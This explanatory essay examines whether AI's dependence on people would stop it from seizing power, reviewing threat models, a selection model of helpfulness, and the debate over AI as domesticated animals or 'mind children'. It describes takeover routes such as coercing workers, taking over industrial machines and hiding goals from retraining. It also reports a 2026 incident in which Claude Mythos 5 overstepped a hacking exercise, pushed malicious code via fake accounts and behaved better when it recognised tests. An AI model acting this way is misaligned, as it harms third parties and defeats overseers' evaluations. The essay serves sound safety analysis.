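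AI Impacts considers several ways an AI might seize power despite depending on people. It might work out how to do everything itself, but unless it had practiced, it would be risking its survival on untested skills. It might practice first, but overseers would find that much easier to spot than a lie about its goals, because chip factories are hard to hide. It might coerce or persuade the skilled workers it needs, but there are many of them in many countries. Or it might not care about surviving, but then it probably lacks the long-term goals that were the reason to expect it to seize power. AI Impacts admits that this last case is not impossible, since some humans commit murder-suicide.

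Yudkowsky and Soares answer in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that an AI doesn't have to build its own supply chain from nothing. It can use people's computers and take over their industrial machines. It could use existing robots to build better robot factories, and existing DNA laboratories to make its own biotechnology, until it no longer needed people.

AI Impacts has a strong case against a sudden massacre by an AI that still needs power-plant workers, but Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that waits until it no longer needs them, so both sides can be right. The AI Impacts argument is weak on detection because it assumes that an AI learning to run a chip factory would alarm people. Companies would like AI to run their chip factories and would pay for it to learn.

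### Whether dependence makes AI helpful

The novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) turns this idea into a model of natural selection. Copies of an AI either spend a fraction *c* of their resources on helping people or put everything into making more copies. In normal periods the second kind multiplies faster. But each period has a probability *p* of a shock, such as a failure of shared hardware, that hits every copy in a lineage at once. Survivors then need restoring, and people prefer to restore the copies that helped them. Behavior that leaves more copies becomes more common, even though no AI in the model plans anything.

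Helpfulness therefore works like insurance. If people always pick out the right copies and offer no reward except restoration, selection favors a helpful share of

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*) × (AI's capacity to restore itself ÷ people's capacity to restore it),

with a minimum of zero and a maximum of one. With shocks in 2% of periods and a cost of 10%, a fully dependent AI population ends up 20% helpful. The share falls to zero once AI can do about a fifth as much restoring as people can. So the incentive to help may vanish long before AI can manage alone.

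People's own behavior can also remove the incentive to help them. If people restore all copies alike, helpful copies gain no advantage over selfish ones. Telling the two apart takes effort, and people may stop doing it, since those who don't make the effort may benefit anyway. Threats are also of limited use, because when evaluators make mistakes, very harsh penalties favor copies that fake helpfulness or escape human control over copies that really help.

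Lo and Zhao's results on extinction resemble those of the simple model above. An AI population that needs people to recover from shocks cannot drive them extinct, because each shock does the AI more damage as the number of people falls. If AI can recover and grow on its own, people survive only if the helpful share is high enough, and a share above zero may still be too low. In one set of 1,000 simulations that differed only in when the shocks came, people came out ahead within ten human generations in 52% of runs.

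Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, so the 52% is not a forecast. Their model assumes that selfish AI activity harms people, so it provides no evidence on whether it would. The model also treats people's willingness to single out helpful AI as an inherited trait that spreads over generations of 25 to 30 years, although a company or government can change its policy in a week. Its most useful result holds despite these limitations. Needing people gives an AI no reason to treat them well unless their help depends on how it treats them.

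### When AI could do without people

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), a post from the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, forecasts how long this dependence will last. It defines a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems and supporting machinery that could keep making more copies indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair power plants, mine quartz, make chips from it and build new data centers. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

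In the 2026 debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee put the chance that AI will no longer need humans within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Much of the gap between Cotra and Lee comes from their views on robots. Factories already produce humanoid robots by the thousands, but they are not very useful, and Cotra suspects that their "brains" limit them more than their bodies do. If so, better AI would quickly make existing bodies valuable. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up something fragile without crushing it. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do most jobs if people redesigned the equipment, perhaps with bigger knobs.

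Lee sees repair as at least as serious a problem. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need fixing after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of affordable robots. He had seen sidewalk delivery robots working well six years earlier and had expected them to be everywhere by now, but they aren't. Cotra replies that robots may not be the only route, since a superintelligent AI might design small self-copying machines that borrow from biology. Lee thinks those could take decades to develop.

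They also disagree about tacit knowledge, which people learn on the job and rarely write down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but leaves the machines and textbooks behind, and thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories running again. Cotra expects companies to have trained AI on those jobs by then because doing so would be profitable, and more capable AI to learn the rest by trial and error. Cotra's answer seems stronger for chip factories, where demand is enormous, than for the thousands of minor suppliers that no one is rushing to automate.

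Cotra argues in a post that AIs might take over the world and keep control while still relying on people for key physical work. Lee can imagine an AI running a whole society through workers who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions, a decade or more before robots could replace them. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez about a similar stage, in which superintelligent AI coaches unskilled builders over their phones.

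An AI's dependence on people protects them because they can refuse to cooperate, and Lee hopes they would. That protection weakens as the AI needs fewer people. Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions, and Lee agrees. If the number fell to a few thousand, an AI could rely on a small group it had coerced or won over. Lee doubts it will fall that far, because someone has to be on site when, for example, a machine breaks down at a mine in Chile.

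Refusing also gets harder as people come to need AI. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses "parity" for the point at which an industry would lose more by removing its AIs than by removing its people. Past that point, a general strike against AI would seriously harm people as well. Butler wrote that machines would depend on people as people depend on the lower animals. That comparison is less comforting than his conclusion, because people have depended on cattle for thousands of years without the cattle ever being in charge.

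## AI as a product and descendant of human culture

The people who build AI choose what to train it on and which behavior to reward, whereas no ape had that kind of influence over human evolution. This difference in origin is a reason to doubt premise 3, which treats AI as a rival species. Some critics think AI is more like a domestic animal, such as cattle, which are docile partly because people bred them to be. Others think it is more like a child.

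Carlsmith gives the difference a lot of weight, but he cautions in a footnote that people may have some control over how AI turns out without having enough. He finds the parallels between evolution and machine learning "somewhat sobering". Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans invented contraception. Similarly, training that rewards one thing may produce an AI that pursues something else.

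### Where a drive to dominate comes from

Yann LeCun, then Meta's head of AI, argued in 2023 that equating intelligence with dominance is a fallacy, since the smartest people do not run the world and are not especially the ones who want to. He traces the wish to dominate to evolution, which made humans a social, hierarchical species. Chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have similar drives, but LeCun says that orangutans, which are clever but not social, do not. He expects engineers to leave the drive out of AI, making it something like a politician's aide who is smarter than the boss but doesn't want the boss's job.

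This is a good reply to anyone who thinks machines will crave status because people do, but premise 2 doesn't require a desire for status. People have pushed orangutans toward extinction mainly by clearing their forests and hunting them, not by trying to outrank them. If domination just means usually getting your way when two parties want the same land, an AI with no interest in rank could still dominate.

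Carlsmith's own worry does not depend on a drive to dominate either. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any large goal, so an AI that plans well has a reason to acquire them, whatever its final aim. This idea is called *instrumental convergence*. LeCun could answer that engineers will design AIs that don't reason this way, but he assumes they know how when he compares AI with the aide.

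### AI as a domestic animal

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition might give AIs selfish drives even if engineers leave them out. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, none of which requires DNA: individuals vary, some variants leave more copies than others, and copies resemble their originals. Hendrycks thinks AI will meet all three because developers will copy the designs that do well and drop the rest.

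He expects this process to favor AIs with weak constraints. An AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has every option that a law-abiding AI has, plus some profitable illegal ones. Companies that have found nothing to correct for months will also check less carefully. A responsible developer can't prevent any of this alone, since less responsible rivals' systems would outcompete its well-behaved ones.

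In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and for most breeds they have selected against aggression. Selection tends to produce selfishness when it is blind, meaning that nobody chooses and whatever survives best spreads. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by that standard AI is domesticated. GPT-5, for example, did not arise because GPT-4 outcompeted other models in the wild. Developers also borrow from one another and redesign systems in large jumps, which makes AI development even less like natural evolution.

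Boudry and Friederich answer the point about competition with the history of other technologies. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want safety, regulators require it, and a disaster can help ruin a company. Legal settlements after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, for example, contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer.

They admit that AI may be harder to regulate. Engineers can list the main ways a reactor fails, but not all the ways a general-purpose AI might fail, and they understand reactors much better than neural networks. Still, breeders succeeded for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, although they sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

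Domesticated AIs are not necessarily safe. An army could select them for lethality, much as people have bred dogs to fight. AIs that copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power would have "gone feral", and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be a grave danger.

Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* also illustrates the limits of domestication. After thousands of years of breeding, dogs still bite and cattle still fight for their lives at the slaughterhouse. The essay offers AI developers a different model, a cow in a Douglas Adams novel that wants to be eaten. An AI like that would not object to being switched off.

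The domestication argument is weakest on deception. An AI that understood how people were selecting it could behave well just to be selected. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair point against Hendrycks, who argues that selfishness builds up over many generations. But an AI could have reason to hide any goal that its makers would remove, even an unselfish one, because it couldn't pursue that goal after retraining. This is instrumental convergence again, which Boudry and Friederich leave outside the scope of their paper.

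Darwin remarked that man "can act only on external and visible characters". Developers who select AIs by their behavior in tests have much the same problem.

### Mind children

Children, unlike domestic animals, do not stay under human control, and they normally outlive their parents and inherit from them. The roboticist Hans Moravec applied this comparison to AI in *Mind Children* (1988).

Moravec writes that organic genes defined our distant ancestors almost completely, but that people now also rely on a vast body of cultural information in nervous systems, libraries and computers. Culture still needs living people, but he predicts that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, it will pass directly from one generation of machines to the next. He calls this a "genetic takeover", after which "our DNA will find itself out of a job".

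Cotra would call AI self-sufficient at roughly this point, but Moravec looks forward to it. He regrets that much of what a person learned is lost when they die, while their genes usually survive in children and other relatives.

Moravec therefore accepts most of the human-dominance argument. He expects humanity's "own artificial progeny" to usurp it, and disagrees with people who fear AI mainly in denying that this would be "oblivion".

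More recent work partly supports the claim that culture has overtaken genes. Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood of the University of Maine argue that culture is becoming the main force in human evolution because it solves problems much faster than genetic change, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Genes take a back seat as culture drives human evolution forward* (2025). Waring thinks humans are still in the middle of this transition. He also expects people's fates to depend increasingly on the strength of their societies, as the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* reports. These claims are about culture that people carry, and they don't show that culture could exist without people.

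### Hanson's argument from descent

The economist Robin Hanson, who worked in AI research from 1984 to 1993, turned the idea of mind children into a reply to people who fear AI. His essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, published by Quillette in 2023, argues roughly as follows:

1. Your "genes" are whatever parts of you code for your behavior and that of your descendants.
2. For at least the last 10,000 years, most human genes in this sense have been cultural.
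3. People are giving AIs many of these genes, such as tendencies to value friendship, music, law and liberty, because they want AIs to share their world.
4. When AIs help to build better AIs, they will tend to pass these tendencies on.
5. AIs are therefore our descendants, and not "co-existing competing aliens".

Hanson thinks that recent progress in AI has set off an instinctive fear of powerful strangers. Evolution selects for instincts to favor one's descendants, however strange they are, so he thinks fighting AI out of this fear would be "a huge evolutionary mistake".

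Hanson compares the fear of AI to a fear of space settlers. Someone might want to ban leaving Earth because space is so much bigger that its inhabitants would eventually dominate and might even kill everyone on Earth. He thinks this would be a mistake, because the settlers would be our descendants too, and nobody has an evolutionary reason to oppose one kind of descendant before it exists. He sees AIs as another kind of settler, spreading through the space of possible minds.

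Hanson allows an exception for people who expect their own descendants to be less well suited to space. With AI, that exception covers almost everyone who has or wants children, because their children will be human rather than AI. Hanson can reply only that cultural descendants also count, so his argument depends heavily on the definition in step 1.

A blogger objects to Hanson's definition of descendants in *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024). A human carries several lines of inheritance, including DNA, culture and the DNA of gut bacteria, and what is good for one may be bad for another. For example, time and money that people spend on learning and spreading ideas cannot go to raising babies. If AI threatens to end the human genetic line, someone who objects is siding with one line against another, not making an evolutionary mistake. The blogger adds that even excreted gut bacteria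 would count as descendants by Hanson's definition. Moravec himself wrote of DNA losing an evolutionary race to "a new kind of competition", which is hard to reconcile with step 5.

People don't care about others in proportion to what those others inherit from them. Parents love adopted children who carry none of their DNA, and few people worry about the future of their gut bacteria. Adoption slightly supports Hanson's argument, because it shows that we can care about someone without genetic kinship. But calling an AI a "descendant" doesn't establish whether it is more like an adopted child or gut bacteria.

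### Whether AI keeps human values

Steps 3 and 4 are factual claims, and they could be false even if AI inherits most of human culture. Language models learn a great deal about what people value, but they could use that information without sharing those values, as a con artist uses an understanding of trust.

An incident in July 2026 bears on the difference. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI had turned on internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure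 the maintainer into accepting the code. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) found that this caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the institute then studied the model in simulated versions of the exercise (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They found that it often decided its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when they asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

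So a model can give the right answer about a human value and still act against it. This is a problem for Hanson, whose argument depends on AIs acting on the values they inherit. The model's behavior doesn't show that Mythos 5 wanted power, since it was trying to complete an exercise. People also act against values they can state, as when someone who knows that stealing is wrong sometimes steals.

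Hanson relies on incentives as well as good character. In another 2023 essay, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* in Quillette, he points out that working adults could try to kill all the retirees and take their property. He thinks people mainly refrain from such things because they fear punishment, disapproval, and a later coalition turning on them. He expects AIs to face similar incentives, and companies to monitor and test them because mistakes are expensive.

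Newer Claude models attacked less often in the tests, as expected if developers are domesticating AI successfully. But their outputs also more often described the situation as a test. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If awareness explains it, developers may be selecting models that behave well in situations that look like tests.

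### Whether human descendants would do better

Hanson argues that our human descendants would not keep our values either. Human cultures are very flexible, and over the last 100,000 years they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. He expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times the present rate, someone who lived to 80 would see 4,000 years' worth of cultural change. Future humans would then be "unaligned" with us too. Hanson accepts that some of them might be alive at the same time as us, in conflict with us and more powerful than we are.

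In a 2024 essay, Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's case as an accusation of prejudice. People who worry about AI fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to murder people, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would leave the future almost worthless. Hanson thinks both beliefs are false. If he is right, the extra fear is just favoritism toward one's own group.

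Carlsmith replies that Hanson infers too quickly that AIs that fit into the human economy will have values like ours. He also doubts that laws would keep protecting people once AIs held most of the hard power. This second point seems like the strongest objection to Hanson's example of the retirees, because the threat of punishment works only while someone can carry it out.

Carlsmith has more sympathy for the argument about future humans, but he concludes that if human values would drift until the future was worthless by our standards, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to influence those values *more*. The drift would be a second problem and wouldn't make the problem with AI any smaller.

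Hanson's side can ask whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks failed to make our values more like theirs. Carlsmith answers that almost anyone is glad of whatever process produced their values, and that even beings that wanted to maximize suffering would be glad we hadn't interfered with theirs. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would approve of our values after thinking it over. Aristotle, for example, might come to agree that slavery is wrong if someone explained why.

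But Hanson doubts that reason has much to do with how values change. If he is right, the Greeks might be horrified by us even after reflecting carefully, and it is hard to see why we should copy their failure to steer the future. Carlsmith still shares some of Hanson's discomfort with trying to control what later generations value.

### Whether such heirs would be acceptable

Even if AIs keep human values, whether they should replace us is a separate moral question. People have often treated one another terribly, so AIs with human values could harm people too. Being related to the victim would not excuse the harm, and a parent may defend himself against a violent son. Even without violence, someone might consider AIs worthy heirs and still want there to be human children.

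Most people also have no part in making AI. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson divides the world into AIs, the owners of AIs and of the things AIs need, and everyone else. Almost everyone alive today belongs to the last group. Hanson writes that if AI suddenly came to dominate the economy, these people would lose most of their wealth and their ability to earn a living wage, and without enough charity most humans might starve. He proposes insurance that would pay out from AI-related assets if AI suddenly took most jobs. This might keep people alive, but it would not give them a say in whether to hand the world over to AI.

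Some people in the AI industry already talk about giving up biological reproduction. In the Guardian article *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, Laura Spinney (2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner party whose guests all worked in AI. According to a European researcher who was there, the host marveled that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, because people could now upload their consciousness instead.

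Nobody can upload a mind yet, and an upload would be a copy or continuation of a particular person, unlike the AIs that Hanson calls our descendants. A guest who chose uploading over having children would be deciding mainly for themselves, while a company that built AIs to succeed humanity would also be deciding for everyone else, including people who want to leave the world to their children.
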